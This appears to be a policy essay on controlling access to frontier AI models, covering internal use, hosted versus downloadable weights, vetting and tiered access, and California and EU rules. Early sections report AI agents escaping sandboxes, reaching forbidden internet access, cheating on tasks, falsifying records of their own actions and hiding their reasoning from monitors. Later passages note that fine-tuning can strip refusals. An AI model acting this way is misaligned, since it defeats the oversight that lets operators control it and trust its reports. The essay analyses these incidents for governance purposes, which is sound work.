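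OpenAI could, in principle, see everything its agents did. In late May, one of its teams noticed messages between agents and forbidden internet access, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand the significance of this activity. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, three days before an internal alert led OpenAI to investigate. A provider that relies on being able to observe internal use therefore needs staff who check the logs and have the authority to stop a run. OpenAI now requires monitoring of reasoning in all tool-using evaluations of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

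The case was unusually large but not unique. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, Anthropic reported that agents had escaped isolated test environments to cheat on tasks, and METR documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones.

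These incidents bear on a proposal to keep the strongest models inside the companies permanently. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen sources in reporting that staff at both companies are debating this. Some of those insiders would go further and stop training new models. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." It reduces misuse by outsiders, but it protects much less against a model that acts against its operators, because a company's own research agents may have very broad permissions.

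Monitoring may also become less dependable. Mills's sources describe advanced internal models that hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it. If a model stayed internal permanently, outsiders could neither test it nor decide what it should be used for. Mills mentions that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Other mathematicians can read the proof but cannot use the model on their own problems. Some people want companies to offer the strongest models' abilities through products for science, mathematics or business. That would be a narrow form of hosted access and would need the same controls.

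### What California and the EU require for internal use

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a law on advanced models, treats internal use separately from deployment, which it defines as making a model available to a third party. The law still gives large developers some duties before deployment. They must publish a framework that explains how they review risks and safeguards before using a model extensively in-house, and how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of such risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose.

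The state keeps these summaries confidential. A developer must publish a report on a model's intended uses and risks only when it deploys the model to others. It must follow its own framework, but the law does not set a level of risk at which internal use has to stop.

The EU's code is stricter on that point. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out commitments that providers of the most capable models can adopt to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories may proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if they have judged its large-scale risks acceptable, with a margin for error. Their report to the EU's AI Office must describe how they use the model, including to develop or oversee other models, but it is due only by the time they place the model on the market. A company that used a model internally for a year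 before selling it would therefore have to judge the risks from the start, but could wait until the model went on the market to report on it.

According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a model normally counts as being on the market when a provider builds it into the provider's own system and puts that system into service, even if no one sells the model. An exception covers purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others, but only if the use does not affect people's rights and the model does not pose systemic risk. Systemic risk is the Act's term for the large-scale risks of the most capable models, so those models cannot rely on the exception. It remains unclear whether a research model that runs only in tests has been put into service.

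The two regimes also have different rules for reporting incidents. The EU code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after they learn that their model was involved. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July, so a report would have been due by 25 July if the code covered the research model. California allows 15 days but covers far fewer kinds of incident. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that OpenAI had no duty to notify the state, because the law covers only deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm and excludes this kind of safety test.

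The text of the law makes that less certain, because it also covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The exclusion for tests applies only to those designed to provoke such deception, and OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. After KQED's article appeared, Wijk and colleagues reported that agents had tried to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained falsified passages, all small. It is arguable whether tricking a scorer counts as subverting a control, and whether the agents' conduct showed a high enough risk. The definition is loose enough that a company can easily conclude it has nothing to report.

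Fifteen US states demanded an account from OpenAI even though it had not released the experimental model. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* even describes the company as having "released" it.

### Hosted access and the firms in between

Hosted access gives the provider four controls that work poorly or not at all on downloaded copies.

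A developer that hosts a model can monitor requests and answers for signs of misuse, including patterns across many accounts that no single customer would notice. It can also read reasoning hidden from users. But a request to find a software flaw looks much the same whether it comes from the software's owner or an attacker.

Rate limits work best against harms that require many requests, such as spam or an automated search through thousands of programs for weaknesses. They don't stop someone who needs only one dangerous answer. They also depend on the provider knowing who its customers are, because a person who opens 50 accounts can send 50,000 requests a day under a limit of 1,000 per account.

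Updates let the provider repair a fault for all its customers at once. But an update can also break tools that use the model, so a hospital has to test its reply-drafting tool again after each one. Providers can keep old versions available for a while, but those versions will still have the fault. A sensible condition is for the provider to give notice of ordinary changes and reserve the right to make urgent safety changes immediately.

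Revoking access for one customer or for everyone prevents future requests but does not recover earlier answers, so a criminal who has already obtained working attack code still has it.

Hosted access can also give away more than the provider intended. *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) points out that users may learn about one part of a model through access to another. Customers of a fine-tuning service never receive the weights, but they may be able to train the model to stop refusing harmful requests. The provider should therefore test the model after hostile fine-tuning before offering the service. Theft of the weights is worse, because it gives the thief the same access as if the provider had released them for download.

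All four controls become weaker when another firm stands between the provider and the user. Take the airline's chat assistant, which a software firm built on an AI company's model. The AI company may see only a single account that carries the messages of 10,000 passengers. If ten of them are using the assistant to write scam emails, closing the account also cuts off the other 9,990. The AI company will hesitate to do that, and the scammers can continue in the meantime.

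The software firm is better placed to act because it can block individual passengers. The provider's contract should require the firm to give each passenger a code that does not reveal their name, keep logs for an agreed period, block passengers on request and report serious incidents. The provider can then ask the firm to block one code, and block the firm's whole account only as a last resort.

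A cloud company that resells the model may run it on its own computers and hold the customer records and logs itself. The provider then needs to settle in the contract who monitors requests, who can shut off a customer and how quickly a new safeguard reaches the reseller's copy. Otherwise a customer banned by the provider could sign up with the reseller. Signatories to the EU code must be ready to describe how other systems use their model, but only as far as they know.

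### Downloadable weights

*PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, from the Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies, universities and civil society groups, notes that once a developer publishes a model's weights, it will in effect be unable to shut down systems others build from them. Kembery and colleagues add that a bad decision in one country can create risks everywhere for as long as copies exist. They also point out that openness may, paradoxically, leave governments knowing less about what criminals can do with a model.

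Safeguards do not reliably keep working once users can download a model's weights. A safety classifier that runs on the provider's computers is not included in the download. Refusals trained into the model are included, but a user can remove them by fine-tuning. Partnership on AI advises developers to build in safety features that users cannot easily remove and, as an additional practice, to test before release whether fine-tuning undoes them. Providers should run that test in every case and judge the release by what the model can do without its refusals.

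Some providers attach a licence that forbids certain uses, which can influence identifiable organisations with money and lawyers. If the licence forbids mass surveillance, a large company will probably not sell a surveillance product built on the model, and the provider can sue if it does. The provider can also ask a website to take down a copy whose description advertises a forbidden use. But the provider has to discover the breach first, and it has no logs from private machines. The licence is also unlikely to deter a fraudster who downloads the weights under a false name.

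Broad licence restrictions can deter the wrong people. A licence that forbids all medical use will deter a careful hospital but not someone selling fake cures. Licences are useful for setting commercial terms and clarifying who is responsible when a known firm breaks the rules, but they are a poor reason to publish a model that would be dangerous if criminals used it.

Despite these drawbacks, downloadable weights offer benefits that hosted access can't fully match. A hospital can run the model on its own computers, so patients' messages never leave the building. A business or government need not worry that a foreign provider will raise the price, change the model or cut off access. Researchers can examine the model's internal workings and repeat an experiment on the same version years later. Speakers of less common languages can adapt the model to their languages when the provider sees no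 profit in doing so. Kembery and colleagues warn that restricting such adaptation would hurt those speakers most, and that tight control in general could delay safety research.

Providers can offer some of the research benefit without publishing the weights. The EU code lists several ways to give outside evaluators access, including an API, a visit to the provider's premises and hardware that the provider supplies. The gains in privacy and independence are harder to get this way because they come from not relying on the provider.

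The risk added by a new open release depends on what people can already download. In late 2026 the best open-weight models are Chinese and are some months behind the strongest closed ones. OpenAI wrote in August that many outside models, including open ones, would soon match the abilities its agents had shown in July. Publishing a model that is weaker than those already available probably adds little risk. The EU code applies the same reasoning to theft, and exempts a model from its security commitment if the model is less capable than at least one that can be downloaded.

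The comparison with open models has to cover the particular ability that causes concern. A small model trained on biology could be worse than the leading open models at almost everything and still be better at one dangerous task. If a model is ahead of the best open models, withholding its weights may delay open access to its abilities by only a few months. The delay is worthwhile if software makers use it to repair the flaws that such a model can find.

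They also give the provider time to learn. Kembery and Reed (2024), in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, suggest a sustained trial through a closely monitored API when the evidence is unclear. Suppose that publishing a model's weights would be worth £10 million a year more than hosted access for two years if the model is harmless, but would do £300 million of harm if it is not. The provider puts the chance of harm at 5%. The expected value of publishing now is

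0.95 × £20 million − 0.05 × £300 million = £4 million.

That looks acceptable. But suppose a six-month hosted trial would reveal the danger 80% of the time. The provider loses a quarter of the benefit, and the expected value becomes

0.95 × £15 million − 0.05 × 0.2 × £300 million = £11.25 million.

With these figures, waiting is better if the trial would reveal the danger at least about a third of the time. This assumes that the trial does no harm and raises no false alarms. It also assumes that hosted use is informative about downloaded use, which is doubtful if the safeguards stay on. The provider should have testers remove the safeguards during the trial and see what the model can do without them.

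### Two decision tools

Partnership on AI's guidance is an online tool in which the user selects a model type, a release type and whether the release is a major update, then receives a list of minimum and recommended practices. The three model types are specialised models with a narrow purpose, more advanced narrow or general models, and frontier models. The four release types are open access, restricted hosted access, closed development and research release.

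Kembery and Reed propose an Access Assessment Matrix, a grid with user groups down the side and forms of access across the top. Each cell gets one of three ratings: strong evidence that access is safe and highly beneficial, a need for more research, or evidence that the risks might outweigh the benefits. Companies would fill in the grid by testing each form of access and assessing each group's skills, time and resources. They would also commit in advance to the evidence that would lead them to grant or withdraw access. Without such commitments, a company might favour whatever brings in the most customers.

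Suppose a provider has a coding model that is better than any downloadable model at finding unknown flaws in common software, but the provider has not yet built a classifier to block attacks. The grid below shows one plausible set of ratings. A sampling API is an ordinary API without fine-tuning.

| | Chat | Sampling API | Fine-tuning API | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governments and AI safety institutes | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unclear |
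| Trusted auditors and partners | Safe | Safe | Unclear | Undesirable |
| Researchers | Safe | Unclear | Unclear | Undesirable |
| Public | Unclear | Unclear | Undesirable | Undesirable |

The matrix gives a definite answer in 10 of its 16 cells. It rules out publishing the weights and supports giving auditors hosted access. It does not settle whether to offer the public a chat service or an API, which are the decisions that matter most to the business. Another assessor who thinks attackers already have good enough tools might also rate public chat as safe, and the matrix has no rule for deciding which assessor is right.

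The table also leaves out safeguards. A classifier that reliably blocked requests for working attacks could change the rating for public chat without any change to the model. The cells also depend on each other. If one research group leaks its copy of the weights, the public has them too, so each cell in the last column should account for how well the group it covers can protect the weights.

Partnership on AI's tool gives a more definite answer about the same model, but only about what type of model it is. The tool lists code generation under the middle type. However, a significant advance on existing abilities is a sign of a frontier model, and when a model fits more than one type, the user must choose the more capable one. The coding model is therefore a frontier model. The user then selects the type of release, so the provider must still decide whether to publish the weights. The tool's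 categories are also dated. Another listed sign of a frontier model is that it can take actions in the real world, so even the airline's booking assistant might qualify.

A provider could use the matrix to rule out forms of access, then use the guidance to find practices for the rest. Neither tool deals properly with internal use. Partnership on AI's "closed development" covers testing before a possible public release. The example matrix has no row for the company's own staff, although Kembery and colleagues include groups inside the company in their wider account of access. The provider should add a row for staff and another for its own AI agents, because the July incident began with agents whose permissions and safeguards differed from any customer's.

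## Deciding between one rule and tiers of access

A provider that hosts a model can offer it to everyone on the same terms or set up tiers, in which different groups of users get the same model under different release conditions. One rule for everyone is cheaper to run and easier to explain. Tiers can keep a dangerous ability from most people who would abuse it while leaving it available to those who need it, but only if the provider can tell the two groups apart well enough.

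### A simple model of vetting

Suppose that a share p of the people who want a model are malicious. Each legitimate user produces a benefit b, and each malicious user does harm h. If everyone gets access, the average net benefit per person is

(1 − p)b − ph,

which is positive only if p is below b/(b + h).

Now suppose that the provider vets applicants, and admits a share L of the legitimate ones and a share M of the malicious ones. This is better than giving nobody access if

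L(1 − p)b > Mph + the cost of vetting per applicant.

The table applies this to 1,000,000 applicants, of whom 0.1% are malicious, with b = 1 and h = 2,000. It omits the cost of vetting. All the numbers are invented.

| Policy | Benefit | Harm | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open access | 999,000 | 2,000,000 | −1,001,000 |
| Vetting with L = 60%, M = 2% | 599,400 | 40,000 | 559,400 |
| Vetting with L = 60%, M = 30% | 599,400 | 600,000 | −600 |
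| No access | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Open access would be worthwhile here only if fewer than about 0.05% of applicants were malicious. Vetting is worthwhile if legitimate applicants are at least twice as likely as malicious ones to get in. A check that only confirms a name might not achieve that, because malicious applicants can also prove who they are. The gain from the better vetting process disappears if checking costs more than about 0.56 per applicant.

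With L at 60% and M at 2%, vetting is the best of the three policies as long as the malicious share is between about 0.02% and 1.5%. Below that range, attackers are too few to justify turning away 40% of honest applicants, and above it, even a 2% admission rate lets in too many attackers. The range is fairly wide, which helps because a provider will rarely know the malicious share precisely.

The provider can also give rejected applicants a restricted version. Suppose that a public version with safeguards keeps 80% of the benefit and reduces the harm per malicious user from 2,000 to 40. Offering it to everyone produces a net benefit of 759,200. Giving vetted users the unrestricted version as well adds 119,880 in benefit and 39,200 in harm, which raises the net benefit to 839,880. But this upper tier adds more harm than benefit once M passes about 6%, compared with 30% when rejected applicants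 got nothing. The more useful the public version is, the stricter the vetting for the upper tier has to be.

### When one leak does most of the harm

In the model, harm rises in proportion to the number of malicious users. That is roughly true of spam but much less true of a working attack on common software, which one person can copy and pass on to thousands of others.

Suppose instead that the full harm of 2,000,000 occurs as soon as one malicious applicant gets in. At M = 2%, about 20 get in, so the harm is almost certain. Vetting then nets about −1.4 million, which is worse than open access because vetting also turns away honest users. Vetting would beat giving nobody access only if it admitted fewer than about one in 2,800 malicious applicants. For abilities like this, a provider should withhold the ability or limit it to a few partners it can watch closely.

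### Marginal risk

The value of h should include only marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing tools make possible. If attackers could do 90% of the harm with other tools, h falls from 2,000 to 200. Open access then nets 799,000, while vetting with L = 60% and M = 2% nets only 595,400, so the better choice switches from vetting to open access even though the model and its users are the same. The same correction applies to b, since a rejected hospital may find another model that is nearly as good.

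*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, uses marginal risk to set the level of scrutiny. A model that exceeds the best closed models would need the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring. One that matches them would need standardised tests, and one well below them would need only simplified tests. Tse and colleagues admit that most current evaluations do not systematically compare a model with existing tools. A provider's claim that its model adds little risk may therefore rest on little evidence.

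Even a correct claim that a release adds little expected harm can mislead, because small additions accumulate. If each of ten releases raises expected harm by 10% over the previous level, the total is 2.6 times as high, although every release looked acceptable compared with the one before. Tse and colleagues recommend reviewing the cumulative trend periodically. One way is to compare each new model with the tools available on a fixed date as well as with its latest rivals.

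They also argue that the acceptable level of capability depends on who could misuse the model, where people will run it and how well society can absorb the harm. The same model might be tolerable in a country that repairs its software quickly but dangerous in one that doesn't. Unlike the publisher of an open-weight model, a provider of hosted access can act on this difference.

### The case for tiers

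The simplest argument for tiers is that restrictions should be proportionate to risk. Many abilities are dual use, meaning that they can help with protective or scientific work but also with attacks. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) points out that the same request can be harmless or harmful depending on who makes it and why. A provider that knows nothing about its users must either refuse some honest researchers or help some attackers. Checking users reduces both errors. It also helps against people who split a harmful task into pieces that each look innocent.

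Measures against misuse also prevent some legitimate use, a problem that *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (2023) calls the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. The paper argues that limits on capabilities become easier to justify as the potential harm grows and as better techniques make the limits more precise.

Tiers can also give defenders a head start. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) suggests giving defenders special access to a model's computer-security abilities, with finer tiers based on how likely and how damaging misuse would be. It also suggests researching how to restrict a general model to particular defensive functions. A security team could then use the model to inspect code without getting access to its knowledge of biology.

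The best evidence on a head start comes from Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected large firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding software flaws. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) uses public records of disclosed flaws to compare these firms with Chinese and Russian technology firms that had no access. The firms with access more than doubled their disclosures, an increase of about 36 per firm each month. They disclosed about 150% more high-impact flaws and took no longer to fix flaws that others reported to them.

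The share of flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4% before the launch. The share fell because more flaws were disclosed, while the number exploited did not change. This is good evidence that the extra disclosures did not help attackers, but much weaker evidence that attacks became less common.

Mosk notes that Anthropic chose the firms, that Chinese firms work under different disclosure rules, and that the records do not show whether users installed the fixes. A check against large firms outside China gave similar results but had to stop in May 2026, before Anthropic expanded the programme. A more important limitation for choosing between one rule and tiers is that the study compares firms with early access to firms without it, so it cannot show what would have happened if attackers had received the model on the same day.

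Finally, a provider can learn from a small release before attempting a larger one. For example, according to Tse and colleagues, Z.AI first had vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then widened access and offered an API, and published the weights for download only after completing its safety evaluations.

A small release is more useful when a model is far ahead of its rivals or when the provider doubts its own tests. But it may be too small to show whether malicious users are rare enough for open access. If a provider tries a model with 1,000 people and finds no misuse, a standard statistical rule implies that the true malicious share could still be as high as about 0.3%, six times the limit for open access in the example above. To show that the share is within that limit, the provider would need about 6,000 users with no misuse, and would have to be confident of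 noticing every case. Vetted users are also a poor guide to how strangers will behave.

### Leaks, disguises and unforeseen uses

Critics of tiers say that restricted access does not stay restricted. If each partner has a 1% chance per year (an invented figure) of letting an attacker use its access, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 12% with 13 partners and 81% with 163. Those are roughly the numbers of organisations in Project Glasswing at its launch and after its June expansion, counting only the partners that Mosk could include. The best reply is that a leaked account is much less serious than leaked weights, because a provider can close the account. This helps only if the provider notices the leak before the attacker gets what they wanted, so a larger programme needs better monitoring as well as more vetting.

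Attackers can also game the categories. If defenders get fewer restrictions, attackers will claim to be defenders, and some will set up a plausible company to support the claim. Vague criteria are harder to game but leave honest applicants unsure what they need to show. A provider can publish its requirements and keep its fraud checks secret, as banks do. It can also re-check a random sample of admitted users, since some may have sold their accounts after passing the first check.

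Tiered access is also difficult because nobody can list in advance everything people will do with a general-purpose model. A hospital with permission only to draft letters may later find that the model is good at spotting billing errors, and it would have to apply again or break the rules to use the model that way. Even if a provider foresees a use, it may be unable to police it, because much of what matters happens after the answer leaves its servers. Providers can reduce the problem by permitting uses by default and adding conditions only for a few identified dangers. This approach would miss dangers nobody has thought of, as would one general rule.

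### Power over who gets access

Tiers give AI companies influence over other industries. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reported in June 2026 that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Security firms, which once competed mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, now also compete on access to models. A provider might favour a large customer, or refuse access to a firm that competes with one of its own products, and describe either decision as a safety measure.

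Three providers already account for about 88% of US companies' production use of AI through APIs, according to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026). Its author works for the AI company Reflection and argues that open-weight models are the remedy for this concentration.

Providers can also restrict people without telling them. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) describes how Anthropic's public model Fable 5 redirected risky requests to a weaker model. Users received a notice, except when the system flagged them as possibly using its answers to train a copy. AI researchers objected, and Anthropic apologised and made this safeguard visible two days after the launch.

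Shevlane answered the general worry about power by saying that governments can regulate access decisions, but that may only move the power to governments. *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*, from the US think tank AEI, warns of "standards devised in secret and enforced through discretionary executive power". A better answer is to make the decisions open to challenge, whoever makes them. Kembery and colleagues want companies to publish their criteria for widening, reversing and refusing access. A provider could also give written reasons for each refusal, set a deadline for decisions, and allow appeals to someone outside the sales department. These measures don't remove the provider's power, but they make favouritism easier to detect.

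### Small firms and poorer countries

Vetting usually favours large, well-known organisations close to the provider. If the paperwork takes two weeks, a bank will hardly notice, but a three-person security firm may give up. This lowers L for the applicants with the fewest alternatives.

Mosk found one such effect among independent researchers who earn money by reporting flaws to software companies and did not have access to Mythos. After the launch, those who had worked only on the code of firms with access reported 57% fewer flaws in that code and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. The programme shifted their work to other companies but did not make them less likely to remain active. This shift may have helped companies without access, though Mosk also found that restricted release opened a gap in software security between countries.

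Some governments are more worried about dependence. In The Straits Times' *For South-east Asia, the AI race is about access, not supremacy* (2026), Zenobia Chan argues that the region needs AI that is locally relevant, continuously available and politically accessible. The Stimson Center cites the US export controls that barred foreign nationals from Fable and Mythos in June 2026, which led Anthropic to withdraw both models entirely because complying was too complicated. Countries that fear a repeat may turn to Chinese models.

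Supporters of tiers can point out that people everywhere use the operating systems and browsers that the favoured firms repaired. A clinic in Jakarta gets the update without applying for access, but it gets no such help with the records software that a local firm wrote. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* proposes that providers work with regional authorities where no credential exists, and approve applicants by hand in the meantime. That would help individual researchers, but not firms excluded because of their nationality, since their exclusion is a political decision that better vetting cannot correct.

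### Rivals that release similar models

Restrictions achieve little if attackers can soon get the same ability elsewhere. The Stimson Center cites an estimate by the researcher Nathan Lambert that open models are only six to nine months behind the best closed ones. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already argued that controlling who gets advanced AI becomes less feasible as more developers can build it.

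A delay of a few months can still be worthwhile. If the figures in the first example are annual, vetting beats open access by about 1.56 million a year, or 780,000 in six months. Once a downloadable rival model lets attackers do 90% of the harm anyway, vetting becomes worse than open access by about 204,000 a year. The provider should therefore start with tiers and remove them when the rival appears. Even the Stimson Center, which opposes access restrictions as a long-term policy, concedes that a temporary one may have been right for Mythos.

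A provider may be slow to lift restrictions because an exclusive product is profitable and people are rarely blamed for being too careful. It can guard against this by giving each restriction an expiry date and requiring new evidence to extend it.

### Rules based on capability, use or company

Legislators have a related choice about what should trigger a legal duty. They can regulate certain uses of AI, models with certain capabilities, or the companies that develop the most advanced models.

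California State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that never became law, took the first approach. It would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that such thresholds are appealing because training compute correlates strongly with capability for a given type of model and is fairly easy to measure, and because a high threshold spares small developers. The Center for Data Innovation prefers to measure capability more directly. It wants Congress to have the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests models, write a definition that changes as models improve.

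*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that compute is becoming a poor proxy for capability. OpenAI's small o1-mini model outperformed many larger models at mathematics and coding, but almost certainly fell below the compute threshold. Companies could also keep a model just under the limit, or dispute whether failed training runs and computer-generated training data count towards it. Using dangerous capabilities as the trigger has a different problem, because a company that does not test for them will not find any. The best answer is to have independent testers do it, but they would need access during training, when capabilities are hardest to assess.

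The EU's AI Act relies partly on rules based on use, and lawmakers in at least a dozen US states have proposed the same basic framework as HB 1709, a use-based bill that Texas considered in early 2025. Supporters say these rules leave developers free to experiment, but Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that they can burden far more people. HB 1709 would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that materially affected access to a job. Because of its broad wording, a company that advertised a vacancy on social media might have had to assess the algorithm that decided who saw the post. Users also cannot be expected to detect or correct a model that deceives them.

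A narrower definition would deal with the vacancy but not the deceptive model. Rules on use are still hard to replace where the harm depends on the setting, as with errors in speech recognition. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that some such rules may be justified, and their proposal leaves out systems built for a single task.

They would instead regulate large developers as companies, much as the United States regulates banks. Their sample law covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research. It could also impose duties that don't concern a model's properties, such as protecting secret algorithms or vetting staff. The July break-in at Hugging Face involved a model that OpenAI never meant to release, so rules that cover only customers' use of a model would not have applied, but a rule of this kind could have.

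A Lawfare article develops the idea into a self-regulatory organisation whose rules would legally bind all frontier developers. The danger is that the industry would control its own regulator. To guard against this, the article proposes that a government agency supervise the organisation and that members be able to appeal to that agency and then to a federal court. The Cato Institute cites FINRA, which oversees US securities firms, as an example of regulation that keeps pace with its industry.

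A company-based trigger can miss a small developer. A firm that spends $50 million on a model trained for biology would fall far below the $1 billion line, even if the model were dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention a hybrid that would help, in which a model's properties trigger duties for the whole company.

A provider cannot use any of these triggers to decide how to treat a particular customer. For a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws, a capability test shows whether the provider needs an upper tier. Within that tier, the bank's use and the hospital's use need different conditions. Company-wide rules have to cover the provider's own staff and agents.

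### The resilience position

Some researchers think the argument over access gets too much attention. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they argue that society needs defences beyond making models behave well and keeping them from people who would misuse them. They call resilience the most neglected of these defences and want it to become central. Their view builds on Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI with electricity and the internet.

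In the vetting model, resilience reduces h. It works against attackers whether or not they apply for access, and it still works after a rival publishes similar weights. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* divides resilience measures into those that avoid a harmful use, defend against it, or remedy its effects. To prepare for an attack on its computers, a hospital might disconnect equipment that does not need the internet, install updates faster, and keep backups that let it reopen the next day.

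Resilience has to improve a great deal before it can replace vetting. If h halves to 1,000 in the first example, open access almost breaks even, but vetting still nets 579,400. Open access becomes the better policy only when harm per attacker has fallen by about 80%. That seems a long way off. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that AI is becoming integral to US critical infrastructure faster than anyone can safeguard against the risks.

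The Stimson Center worries that restrictions lengthen the wait by taking up money and political attention. It notes that the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from the federal cybersecurity agency's 2027 budget as demand for repairs was rising. The proposal shows that the government was neglecting resilience, but not that access restrictions were the cause. Restrictions and resilience can also support each other. Kapoor and colleagues themselves say that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they object when preserving the status quo becomes the goal.

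### Evidence that could change the decision

In 2024 Kembery and colleagues complained that most work on model access rested on theoretical risks and benefits. Much of the missing evidence would not be difficult to collect. A provider could estimate M by hiring testers to apply under false pretences and counting how many get through. It could also ask a sample of rejected applicants for more proof, to learn how many honest people it turns away. Supporters of tiers should reconsider if the testers get in about as often as genuine applicants, or if accounts regularly leak without anyone noticing.

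Opponents should reconsider if a head start leads to fewer successful attacks, not just more repairs. This can be tested when an open-weight model matches Mythos Preview, which Lambert estimates will happen between October 2026 and January 2027. If attacks then rise sharply against other companies' software but much less against the products of firms that had early access, the delay was probably useful. If attacks hardly rise at all, the restriction may have been unnecessary, although repairs made in the meantime could also explain this.

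The main test of the resilience position is how quickly hospitals, water companies and other users install repairs. If they still take months, finding flaws faster will not protect them, and the case for restricting access remains stronger. Deciding whether to base rules on capability, use or company requires a public record of serious incidents that notes which kind of rule would have applied to each. If most incidents begin inside large developers, as the July break-in did, that favours company-based rules. A series of incidents involving small firms' models would count against a spending threshold, and a series involving ordinary models in hiring or medicine would favour rules on use.

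## Giving vetted users fewer restrictions

A provider that chooses tiers needs a procedure for deciding who enters the upper tier and what changes for them. In 2025 Anthropic used a simple procedure, exempting some users from its safety classifiers after staff had vetted them by hand. These classifiers are separate AI systems that detect risky requests or answers and block or reroute them. The staff checked whether an organisation was legitimate, whether it complied with Anthropic's policies and how it protected its information. In 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI ran standing trusted-access programmes, in which users who passed a check of identity and purpose faced fewer restrictions.

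### The steps and how each can fail

Such a programme usually has eight steps, and each can fail in a way the provider will notice only if it looks for the signs.

| Step | What the provider does | How it fails | How the failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Opens the tier to certain groups, such as security firms | The list leaves out honest users, such as freelancers | Many rejected applicants pass once they send more proof |
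| Identity | Checks a passport or a company's registration | A criminal registers a real company or borrows a name | Several applicants share an address or a payment card |
| Purpose | Asks what the team does and how it will use the model | The applicant lies, or the work changes later | Requests do not match the application |
| Lifting safeguards | Turns off those that obstruct the stated work | It turns off too many or too few | Audits find harmful answers, or approved users are still blocked |
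| Logging | Keeps requests and answers, and flags suspicious ones | Nobody reads the flags, or the abuse outlasts the logs | Victims report an attack before the provider notices |
| Limits on sharing | Names the users, caps their number and bans resale | Colleagues share a login, or a product passes answers to strangers | One account does more work than one team could |
| Review | Checks users again after a set time | Approval outlasts the job it was for | Former employees still have access |
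| Withdrawal | Closes the account | The user already has what they wanted | The same person applies again under a new name |

Identity and purpose checks are easy to trust too much. McPhillips's CNN article *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* describes five cases in which users got around Anthropic's regional blocks and disguised the purpose of their research. Some of the work may have been gain-of-function research, which can make a germ more dangerous. Vetting is stricter than ordinary account controls, but someone who hides their location and purpose to get past those controls will probably also lie on an application form.

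The check can be quick for honest users. In a researcher's account published by the security site AppSec Santa (2026), Claude, Anthropic's AI model, blocked their work in the morning, and Anthropic approved them for its programme that afternoon. The researcher's skill and intentions were the same, but Anthropic knew more about them. Because approved accounts have fewer restrictions, they are also more valuable to thieves, so most programmes now set rules for how users sign in.

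### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's Project Glasswing, the head start for defenders that Nolan (2026) described in *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos*, began in April with about 50 organisations. It did not begin with an open application process.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing. They are in more than 15 countries, and many work in power, water, healthcare and communications. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on the code of any of them could be catastrophic. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new partner had to meet security requirements before it got access.

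That criterion favours organisations whose software many others depend on, which is sensible when places are few. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to name the new partners, so outsiders cannot easily check how it applied the criterion. There is a reasonable case for secrecy, since attackers could use a public list to choose whose accounts to steal.

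By June the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic said the bottleneck was now verifying, disclosing and repairing them. In October Anthropic (2026) conceded that the project had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. It announced free scans for open-source projects and a programme that sends engineers as well as models to operators of critical infrastructure. A provider should therefore ask whether it can trust applicants and also what they can do with the results.

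### One model under two names

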